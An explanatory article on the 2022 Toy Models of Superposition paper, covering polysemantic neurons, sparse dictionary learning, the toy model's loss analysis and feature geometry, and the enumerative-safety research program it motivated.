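# Toy models of superposition and the sparse autoencoder research program they started

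## Features, neurons and sparse coding before 2022

In superposition, an artificial neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve at this spot in the image". Superposition is studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out from a trained network's weights and internal activity which computations it carries out. Overlapping features make this harder because individual units of the network then have no single meaning.

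In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough that they could watch superposition appear. Over the next four years, much of the field's work went into tools for undoing superposition in language models, especially the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Both superposition and sparse autoencoders had forerunners in neuroscience and in the study of word meanings.

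### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to one coordinate axis of that space. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, so each neuron is a direction, but most directions combine several neurons.

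Most language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. One matrix maps the vector to a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number, and a second matrix maps the list back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP neurons.

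Elhage and colleagues explain why the coordinates of the residual stream should not be called neurons. Rotating every vector in the stream and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would change every coordinate but not what the network computes, so the original coordinates are not special. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which breaks this symmetry and gives features some reason to line up with neurons, though they don't have to.

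Under the linear representation hypothesis, features correspond to directions in activation space and add up linearly. If the features of some input have the values f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and w₁, w₂, w₃ are their directions, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The best-known support for the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction. Computing a feature, such as whether a text is in French, may still take many nonlinear steps, because the hypothesis concerns only how the network represents the result. It also does not limit the number of directions or require them to be at right angles.

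Researchers still disagree about what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively preferred to define features as properties that would each have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network.

### The plan to read networks neuron by neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI proposed the most ambitious version of the older plan. They would study individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1, then the weights between them, and so assemble "circuits", which are small subgraphs of the network that carry out a recognisable algorithm.

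Olah and colleagues' best case was a family of neurons that respond to curves. Each neuron fires for curves in one orientation. When the researchers rotated an image that made one neuron fire, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. A curve neuron in a later layer has positive weights from cruder curve neurons in an earlier layer. These weights are arranged along a curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for a tangent at each point. The researchers then set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, based on their account of how it works, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals, a kind of test that few claims about the inside of a neural network had passed.

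This approach depended on each neuron having one meaning, but many neurons do not. Neuron 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share some visual quality by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs or shiny car fronts, and the researchers found nothing that these had in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties of the input is called polysemantic.

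Such neurons undermine the plan's second step. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can consider these separately. The weight might serve to count car fronts towards "vehicle", and its effect on cats might be a side effect that another weight cancels.

One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Since the network already had a clean car detector, the mixing could hardly be a failure to distinguish cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still distinguish cars from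 dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

Geometry makes it plausible that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. When feature directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature adds a false signal, called interference, to the readout of another. For example, two features might have the directions (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.98). When only the second feature is active, with value 1, a readout along the first direction gives 0.2 instead of zero. Such errors are rare if features are rarely active.

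Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a rotation is enough to produce them. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both coordinates then depend on both features, but the sum of the coordinates isolates the first feature and their difference isolates the second, without any interference. This is not superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions. A catalogue of polysemantic neurons therefore could not settle whether networks hold more features than dimensions.

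In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) credits Nguyen and colleagues with first observing polysemantic neurons in deep networks, in 2016, and Olah with emphasizing, from 2018 onward, how serious a problem they were for interpretability. Neuroscientists had already observed the same phenomenon in brains, perhaps as early as 1998, and call it "mixed selectivity".

### Dictionary learning

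If the meaningful directions are not the axes, someone has to find them. Dictionary learning is a way of doing so from the data alone. Given a large collection of vectors x, each with d entries, it looks for n directions φ₁, …, φₙ (the dictionary) such that each vector is close to a sum of a few of them:

x = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₙφₙ + ε

Here ε is a small leftover error, and nearly all the coefficients α are zero for any given x. Neuroscientists call this problem sparse coding. The equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with both the directions and the feature values unknown.

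A dictionary is overcomplete when n is larger than d, which is the case that matters for superposition. The same vector then has infinitely many expansions, and the demand for sparsity has to choose among them. A common method minimises

‖x − (α₁φ₁ + … + αₙφₙ)‖² + λ(|α₁| + … + |αₙ|)

where the first term is the squared error and the second charges for every coefficient in use. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the data vector is (1, 1). The first two directions reproduce it with coefficients 1 and 1, at a charge of 2λ. The third does it alone with coefficient 1.41, at a charge of 1.41λ, and so wins. The learning procedure alternates: it finds the best coefficients for the current directions, adjusts the directions a little to reduce the remaining error, and starts again. The researcher chooses λ, and with it how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

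Mathematical results from the neighbouring field of compressed sensing gave reason to hope that so few dimensions could suffice. Elhage and colleagues summarise them as showing that n values, of which at most k are nonzero, can be recovered from on the order of k log(n/k) measurements. The required dimension thus depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. Dictionary learning is harder because the directions, which are known in compressed sensing, must be found along with the coefficients.

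The method's classic application is to vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to short, oriented edges at a particular scale. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread across the whole image patch and look nothing like what those cells respond to. Olshausen and Field instead used an objective of the kind described above to train 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. Most of the patterns became localised, oriented edges. They also composed artificial images from components they had chosen, some of them overlapping, and checked that the algorithm recovered those components. Later interpretability work lacked this kind of control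 and needed it.

That dictionary had fewer patterns (192) than the image had pixels (256), though the algorithm allowed more. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied the case in which the patterns outnumber the effective dimensions of the input. Elhage and colleagues note that interpretability reverses the role of neurons in this work. Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the sparse code for a dense image, whereas interpretability researchers treat neurons as the dense data and hope that a sparse code underlies them.

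Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) put the method to that second use on word embeddings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. A word such as "tie" has one vector but several senses, including a garment, a drawn match and an act of fastening. Arora and colleagues argued that the word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have as separate words. They derived this from a simple statistical model of text, in which each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. To test it, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, trained new vectors for these, and compared them with the predicted sums. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary.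 By comparison, random vectors in the 300-dimensional space they used are nearly perpendicular.

The vector for "tie" is not enough on its own to determine which sense vectors it is a sum of. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed all words at once, since the clothing sense of "tie" should share a component with "jacket" and "shoe". They fitted about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowed each word at most five. The words nearest to the five atoms for "tie" include trousers and blouse; season and teams; goalless and equaliser; wires and cables; and soprano and baritone. The last atom is a mistake, and they reported that the fifth atom often was. Allowing more than five added atoms that matched no sense of the word, and about 100 of all the atoms looked meaningless. When picking a word's true senses from a list of 20 candidates, their method reached 65 per cent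 precision and 75 per cent recall, about the level of non-native English speakers.

Fitting 2,000 directions into 300 dimensions is superposition as the term was used in 2022, and Arora and colleagues used the same word. Elhage and colleagues say they know of no earlier reference to superposition in artificial neural networks. They also credit Gabriel Goh, later a co-author of *Zoom In*, with extending the idea to other kinds of embedding vectors in 2016.

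Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), a group that included Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They studied BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Because each layer adds to a running sum, they expected features from early layers to persist in later ones, so they learned one overcomplete dictionary for all layers together. Many of the learned directions had a discernible meaning, while single dimensions of BERT's vectors did not. One direction responded to every use of the word "left" at the input, but by the fourth layer it responded almost only where "left" was a verb. A classifier that used only this direction's coefficient distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained specifically to label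 parts of speech. This result covers only one word and one hand-picked direction. Other directions responded to runs of adjectives, or to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, a pattern nobody had thought to search for.

Yun and colleagues varied the text and watched the coefficients change. They did not alter a coefficient inside BERT to see whether the output changed, so their results show that the information was present along those directions, but not whether BERT used it. They also had no list of BERT's true features to compare with their dictionary, whereas Olshausen and Field knew the true features of their artificial images. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that a neural network stores features in superposition.

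### Kuhn's terms

Some of the later dispute about this research uses terms from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. An exemplar is a solved problem that teaches a research community what its problems and solutions look like, as the pendulum does for students of mechanics. Normal science is solving puzzles within a framework that researchers don't question. An anomaly is a finding that the framework gave no reason to expect and its methods fail to explain. Researchers can tolerate anomalies for a long time. A crisis begins when there are so many that people in the field openly debate its basic assumptions, and it ends when the field generally accepts a framework that handles the anomalies better.

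## The 2022 toy model and what it showed

Elhage and colleagues had no list of a real network's features, so they generated lists of numbers and treated each number as a feature. They then trained a small network to compress each list into fewer dimensions and restore it. The trained weights showed which features the network had kept and how much their directions overlapped.

### The model and its assumptions

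An input x is a list of n feature values. The network multiplies it by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h with m entries, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction along which the network writes feature i. The decoder uses Wᵀ, so it reads each feature along the same direction. In the matrix WᵀW, the diagonal entries ‖Wᵢ‖² give the strength with which each feature passes through, and the off-diagonal entries Wᵢ·Wⱼ give the interference between features i and j. The bias b adds a constant to each output. The final ReLU stands in for the nonlinear function that a real network would apply when it uses its features. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU for comparison.

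Training minimises a squared error in which each feature has a weight Iᵢ, its importance:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each feature is zero with probability S = 1 − p, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Elhage and colleagues chose the uniform distribution arbitrarily. In most experiments, all features have the same density p. They considered sparsity realistic because most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. Features differ in importance because some are more useful than others for a given task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is especially useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

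The set-up idealizes real features in at least five ways:

- Features are linear. The hidden vector is a sum of fixed directions by construction, so the experiments cannot show whether a network would choose this way of representing things.
- Features are one-dimensional. Each is a single number with a single direction.
- Features are sparse, and the experimenter sets how sparse.
- Features are independent of each other, except in a few experiments that link them on purpose.
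- The number of features is known, because n is a setting of the experiment.

The toy network also has a simpler task than a language model does. It only has to reconstruct its input, and the experimenter sets how much the error on each feature counts. In a language model, a feature's importance depends on how later layers use it.

### Feature benefit and interference

In the first experiment, 20 features shared five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The linear model always represented the five most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. The ReLU model did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five, first by arranging less important features in antipodal pairs (two features with exactly opposite directions). At high sparsity, every feature overlapped with others.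 A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions showed a similar pattern.

To explain the difference, Elhage and colleagues adapted a known result about linear networks, which gives a loss of roughly this form:

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, an effect *Toy Models of Superposition* calls feature benefit. The second sum is interference, and it rises whenever two feature directions are not perpendicular. In a linear model, representing an extra feature always adds at least as much interference as benefit.

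In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) give a short proof that, for equally important features with values symmetric around zero, overlapping directions can do no better than giving m features a dimension each. The improvement over storing nothing is proportional to the sum of 2λ − λ² over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. Since W has only m rows, at most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero. Each term is at most 1, so the sum is at most m, and giving m features a dimension each reaches that maximum.

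The ReLU changes the second sum. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active at once. If features are sparse enough, the inputs with no active feature or only one dominate. With no active feature, the only possible errors come from positive biases. With one active feature i of value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, the false signal for feature j is below zero, and the ReLU removes it, so it adds nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, but it also weakens the true signal, so Wᵢ has to be longer to compensate. Superposition still causes error, mostly when overlapping features are active together, because the negative interference then subtracts from a feature that is present.

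### Two features in one dimension

The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues worked out the losses for this case in a notebook, but the arithmetic below was done separately for this report. The features are independent and each has density p. The first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, which is at most 1.

The network can drop the second feature by setting W = [1, 0]. The first feature then passes through unchanged. The output for the second is a constant, and the best constant is the feature's average, p/2. The error that remains is the feature's variance. The square of a value spread evenly over [0, 1] averages 1/3, so the mean square of the feature is p/3, its variance is p/3 − p²/4, and the cost is

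I(p/3 − p²/4).

Alternatively, the network can store both features as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], with zero bias. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. Both features are active with probability p². In that case the larger one comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Both errors equal the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The cost is therefore

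p²(1 + I)/6.

The pair costs less than dropping the second feature if p²(1 + I)/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4), which simplifies to

p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The threshold is 4/7, or about 0.57, for equally important features and 0.16 when the second feature has a tenth of the importance of the first. Well below the threshold, the pair has a much lower loss than dropping a feature. With I = 1 and p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 for the pair and 0.031 for dropping a feature. The calculation compares only these two solutions, and the network may learn a better one.

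Without the ReLU, storing the same pair would be no better than storing neither feature. Each output would contain the other feature's full value as an error, and even with the best bias the total loss would be (1 + I)(p/3 − p²/4) in both cases. Shi and colleagues show more generally that as two features sharing one dimension become sparser, the fraction of their variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained approaches zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained.

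In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without the bias exactly, for all values of the two weights, and found a solution they had missed. When features are dense and both are important, the best weights have the same sign and are both close to 1/√2. Each output is then about (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two features, so the network cannot distinguish them. McGrath called this a "confused feature".

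By the same arithmetic as above, the confused solution has a loss of (1 + I)(p/3 − p²/4)/2. When the features are equally important, this equals the loss from dropping one of them and using the best bias. McGrath's analysis has no bias, so dropping a feature gives a higher loss, p/3. At equal importance, then, the confused solution is better than dropping a feature only because there is no bias.

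### How sharp the transitions are

Elhage and colleagues mapped the two-feature case by training ten networks at each combination of density (from 1 down to 0.01) and importance of the second feature (from 0.1 to 10). The resulting diagram has three regions: the network leaves out the second feature, stores only the second feature, or stores both as an antipodal pair. The antipodal region grows as density falls. The borders between regions looked sharp, and Elhage and colleagues compared them to phase changes such as the freezing of water. A second diagram, calculated from the losses of the three fixed solutions, looked much the same.

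The calculated diagram is weak evidence that the transitions are sharp, because comparing a few fixed solutions and picking the one with the lowest loss always gives an abrupt switch where two losses cross. McGrath let the weights vary freely and got a mixed result. In one part of the diagram, the best weights change smoothly from one solution to the next, which explains a blurry patch in the trained networks' results where the three regions meet. But the change from the antipodal to the confused solution seems abrupt.

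Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions and again found sharp borders. Their calculation covered only solutions that ignore one feature or put two in an antipodal pair. They left out the equilateral triangle, in which all three features overlap equally, although triangles appeared in their larger networks.

### Shapes and fractions of a dimension

The larger networks had 400 features, all equally important and equally sparse, in 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of represented features by adding up ‖Wᵢ‖², which is close to 1 for a represented feature and close to 0 for an ignored one. They divided 30 by this sum to get the average number of dimensions per feature. As the features became sparser, this average fell unevenly, staying near 1 for a while and then near 1/2, where the features formed antipodal pairs.

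To see what happened to individual features, they defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how much all features, including i itself, point along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, a feature's overlap is 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two, which gives 1/2.5 = 2/5.

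The scores of the 400 features clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction belonged to a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The shapes, such as the square antiprism (a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees), resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. This is because, if all represented features have length 1 and equal importance, and the bias is zero, only the interference term of the loss can change. Minimising that term means spreading points over a sphere, with a slightly unusual rule for how strongly they repel.

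Elhage and colleagues noticed that the networks divided the 30-dimensional space into small perpendicular subspaces, each with its own shape, which is why the shapes had only one to three dimensions. When five features shared three dimensions, for example, three formed a triangle and got 2/3 of a dimension each, and the other two formed a pair at right angles to it and got 1/2 each, rather than all five getting 3/5. Features in different subspaces do not interfere with each other, so only a few others can disturb any given feature. This makes the earlier argument about one active feature more plausible for large networks, because although several of 400 features are usually active at once, two that overlap seldom are.

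The dimensionalities of all features tended to add up to the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, later explained that this happens because a feature's dimensionality equals its leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra, when the directions are evenly spread. Leverage scores always add up to the rank of the matrix.

Features form regular shapes only when they are all alike. To test unequal features, Elhage and colleagues took five features in two dimensions, each with density 0.05, and changed the density of one. The pentagon stretched, giving that feature more room when it was denser and less when it was sparser. Once it was about 2.5 times sparser than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network dropped the sparser feature.

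In a training run that ended with all features in antipodal pairs, the dimensionalities of individual features jumped from one value to another, and the loss dropped at the same time. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many such jumps, but they had tested this only in the toy model.

### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear in the same pictures. Elhage and colleagues imitated this dependence with sets of features that were always active together, though with unrelated values, and with sets in which only one feature could be active at a time.

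With two sets of two features in two dimensions, the model placed features that occurred together at right angles and features that excluded each other in opposite directions. This is because, in the two-feature case, an antipodal pair adds loss only on inputs where both features are active. If that never happens, the pair adds no loss. If the features always appear together, the loss is p(1 + I)/6 instead of the p²(1 + I)/6 for independent features. At any density, that is more than the loss from dropping the second feature.

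When three correlated pairs had to share two dimensions, there was not enough room to put features at right angles, so the network put the members of each pair side by side. At densities below about 0.05, all six features had their own directions. As density rose, one pair after another merged into a single direction that represented the sum of its two members, and above about 0.25 all three pairs had merged. In the densest runs the network did the same as principal component analysis. The merged direction is McGrath's confused feature again, but here it has a clear advantage over dropping a feature. For two equally important features that always occur together, merging them gives a loss of p/12 by the same arithmetic, while dropping one gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, nearly four times as much when p is small.

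This result complicates the idea that a direction corresponds to one feature, because the network used one direction for what the experimenter counted as two features. Anyone can check this in the toy model against the known list of features, but in a real network a merged pair would look like a single feature.

A larger run had two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The features within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps were between the sets. If real networks behave the same way, principal component analysis might find the features in a narrow kind of text, where only one set is active. Elhage and colleagues did not think this method would be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

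### How many features can fit

The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension m, but the number of usable features does not. Elhage and colleagues prove that if a toy model can accurately restore every input with at most k of its n features active, and its matrix W roughly preserves the lengths of such inputs, then m must be at least of order k log(n/k). The proof turns the toy model into a compressed sensing method, which keeps the k largest entries of the model's output and solves a simple optimisation problem to make them exact. Known lower bounds for compressed sensing then apply to the toy model.

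With n features of density p, about pn are active at once. Putting k = pn into the bound gives

m ≥ constant × n p log(1/p)

At a fixed density, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, because adding features also raises the number active at once. Leaving aside the unknown constant, the bound allows about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 145 at p = 0.001. A toy model may fall well short of these upper limits because it has to decode with one matrix and one ReLU, whereas compressed sensing can run a full optimisation for each input. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination of them, while sparse optimisation needs a width only linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

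Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner studied the same question by analyzing the loss. Their model is almost the same as the 2022 model, but it has no bias, its feature values are symmetric around zero, all its features are equally important, and its activation function is an odd power, such as t³, instead of the ReLU. They measured how much the best possible weights reduce the loss compared with storing nothing. Without superposition, or without a nonlinear function, the reduction is of order pm. With superposition and the function t³, it is of order pm³, provided that p is below about 1/m³ and there are more than m³ features. For ten dimensions and p = 0.001, superposition would increase the reduction about 100-fold, up to a constant factor. A cubic function helps because it shrinks small numbers far more than large ones, so an interference of 0.2 becomes 0.008 while a true signal of 1 remains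 1.

These proofs concern the best possible weights, which training may not find. The two researchers also optimised small cases numerically and saw the predicted trend at low density. For denser features, their upper and lower bounds differ, and how much superposition helps there is still unknown. Their cubic result also does not carry over directly to the ReLU.

Packing features tightly also makes a model easier to attack. Because of interference, the output for one feature depends slightly on many others, so an attacker can cause a large error by changing each of them a little. Elhage and colleagues limited the changes to a tenth of the average input size and found that the damage more than tripled as superposition appeared, rising in step with the number of features per dimension.

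### Computing with overlapping features

Like the residual stream, the hidden layer of the model described so far has no neurons in the strict sense. The model can show that features overlap, but not why some neurons represent one feature and others several. Elhage and colleagues therefore put a ReLU on the hidden layer too. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature as long as density was above about 0.5. As density fell, more neurons responded to several features, and below about 0.04 each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each feature could have its own.

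This version had a flaw. Copying the input does not require a nonlinear hidden layer, and the networks found ways to make the ReLU irrelevant, for instance by using positive biases that kept every neuron above zero. Elhage and colleagues needed a task for which the ReLU was useful, and chose the absolute value. Features could now be negative, and the network had to output |x| for each:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

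y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly, and a network with three features and six neurons learned to do this. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before.

At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron represented a single feature. At 0.1, a few neurons also represented other features. At 0.03, a small group of neurons each represented many unimportant features, while the rest still represented one. At 0.001, all neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons at intermediate densities had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. Such a neuron would seem to have one meaning to anyone who examined only the inputs that activate it most.

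Elhage and colleagues traced how one of the networks avoided the worst errors. Suppose a neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its activation to output A with weight ½ and to output B with weight 2. Each feature then reaches its own output at the right size. When only B is active, with a value of −1, the neuron's activation is ½, so output B correctly receives 1 and output A receives a false signal of only ¼. But when only A is active, with a value of 1, output B receives a false signal of 4. A second neuron responds to A and turns this positive interference into negative interference by pushing output B far below zero, where the final ReLU removes the error.

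This experiment showed that a network can do useful computation with features that share neurons, but not how much it can do. Elhage and colleagues could not use the loss to measure the gain, because changing the density also changes the difficulty of the task. The absolute value is an easy case, since each output depends on a single input feature. They left open whether it is representative, and later theory gives some reason for caution. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of logical tasks on sparse inputs, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

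### Replications and the authors' expectations

Several outside researchers used their own code to reproduce the main results from an early draft, and Elhage and colleagues published these researchers' comments with the paper. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, the phase diagrams and the plot of dimensions per feature. McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clustering of dimensionalities and the jumps during training. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, confirmed the results of the experiments that used a ReLU on the hidden layer.

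The replications make it very unlikely that the results came from a bug, but they also showed that some details depend on the model's design. Sachan found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions, so a threshold such as 0.57 applies to ReLU models with evenly spread values, not to neural networks in general. Two of the original authors added that the shapes become cleaner when more features have to fit in the same space and when training lasts longer.

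All of these experiments used invented features, so they could not show that language models or image classifiers use superposition. Elhage and colleagues argued only that the toy model agreed with observations of real networks, for example that polysemantic and single-meaning neurons often occur in the same layer. They expected superposition and this mix of neurons to carry over to real networks, and thought the link with adversarial attacks might too. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the jumps during training. They said the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

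## The research program the paper proposed

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition because they thought it stood in the way of proving anything about a model's safety. They wanted to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, which nobody knew how to do. They proposed to start by listing every feature the model has, an idea they called "enumerative safety". They credited Nelson Elhage with seeing its importance and Dario Amodei with developing it.

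### A list of everything a model represents

A complete list of a model's features would let researchers say that certain kinds of circuit don't exist anywhere in the model, which no number of test prompts can establish. The list would also help against dangers that nobody has thought of, because an unforeseen mechanism would still have to consist of features on it.

In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues conceded that showing a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature, the most obvious use of the list, is not quite the right aim. A model that represents the world has to represent deception too, if only to follow the plot of a novel. They suggested the subtler claim that none of the model's deception features takes part in certain circuits. This is harder to establish because it requires a reliable account of the connections between features in addition to the list, and a single missing feature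 could invalidate it. Critics later questioned the program's goal.

Superposition makes it hard to list a network's features. If every feature had its own neuron, a list of the neurons would be enough, but overlapping features have no such ready-made list. Conversely, anyone who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to work out which features are active on a given input, and so unfold the activations into those of a larger network without overlap. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method of enumerating features a "solution to superposition".

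Superposition also makes simpler safety checks less reliable. For example, a check for manipulation could measure the cosine similarity between a model's current activations and its activations on known examples of manipulation. When feature directions overlap, unrelated features can produce a high similarity.

### Three routes and their expected costs

Elhage and colleagues saw three ways forward: train models that have no superposition, find the overlapping directions in ordinary models after training, or change models just enough to make the directions easier to find. They thought all three were possible if the model did not need to be competitive, but very difficult for modern language models.

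Superposition is easy to remove from the toy model by penalizing the size of the hidden activations, but the network then drops its less important features. A language model would lose a lot this way. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models can produce facts about people with a modest public presence, including several of themselves, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. Superposition lets a model store such rare features with little capacity, so it may make the model behave like a much larger one.

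*Toy Models of Superposition* cited the sharp transitions in its toy model as a reason to hope that superposition could be eliminated. If superposition is a phase, there may be conditions under which it is absent altogether, not merely reduced. The transitions gave little support for this hope, since McGrath's exact solution had shown that some of them are gradual. The paper also argued that even a weak model without superposition would be useful for research, because its known features could serve as a reference for studying ordinary models.

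Finding the directions afterwards is a dictionary learning problem, and it leaves the model's performance alone. Elhage and colleagues expected four difficulties:

- Nobody knows how many features to look for.
- The directions would act as "virtual neurons", so there would be a gap between the description and the parts of the network that do the computing.
- The calculation would be enormous. It might start from a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and look for a thousand times as many directions as neurons, or more.
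- Interference would no longer help. During training it raises the loss and so discourages superposition, but after training the remaining overlap is fixed.

For the hybrid route, *Toy Models of Superposition* argued that a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss, because training ought to settle on the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss, and the slope at a minimum is zero. The argument does not show how large a reduction would be useful, or how large it could be before the increase in loss started to matter.

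### Early attempts to build clearer models

Anthropic had tried to reduce superposition by design even before the toy model appeared. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and the largest numbers get most of the total. Multiplying each number by its share leaves the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35 to 60 per cent, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

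With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales each vector to a standard size. Rescaling also enlarges signals that SoLU has just shrunk, and they came to suspect that this let superposition through in the small activations. SoLU seemed to make some features readable while hiding others more deeply. This helps researchers understand more neurons, but it may not bring them closer to a complete list of features.

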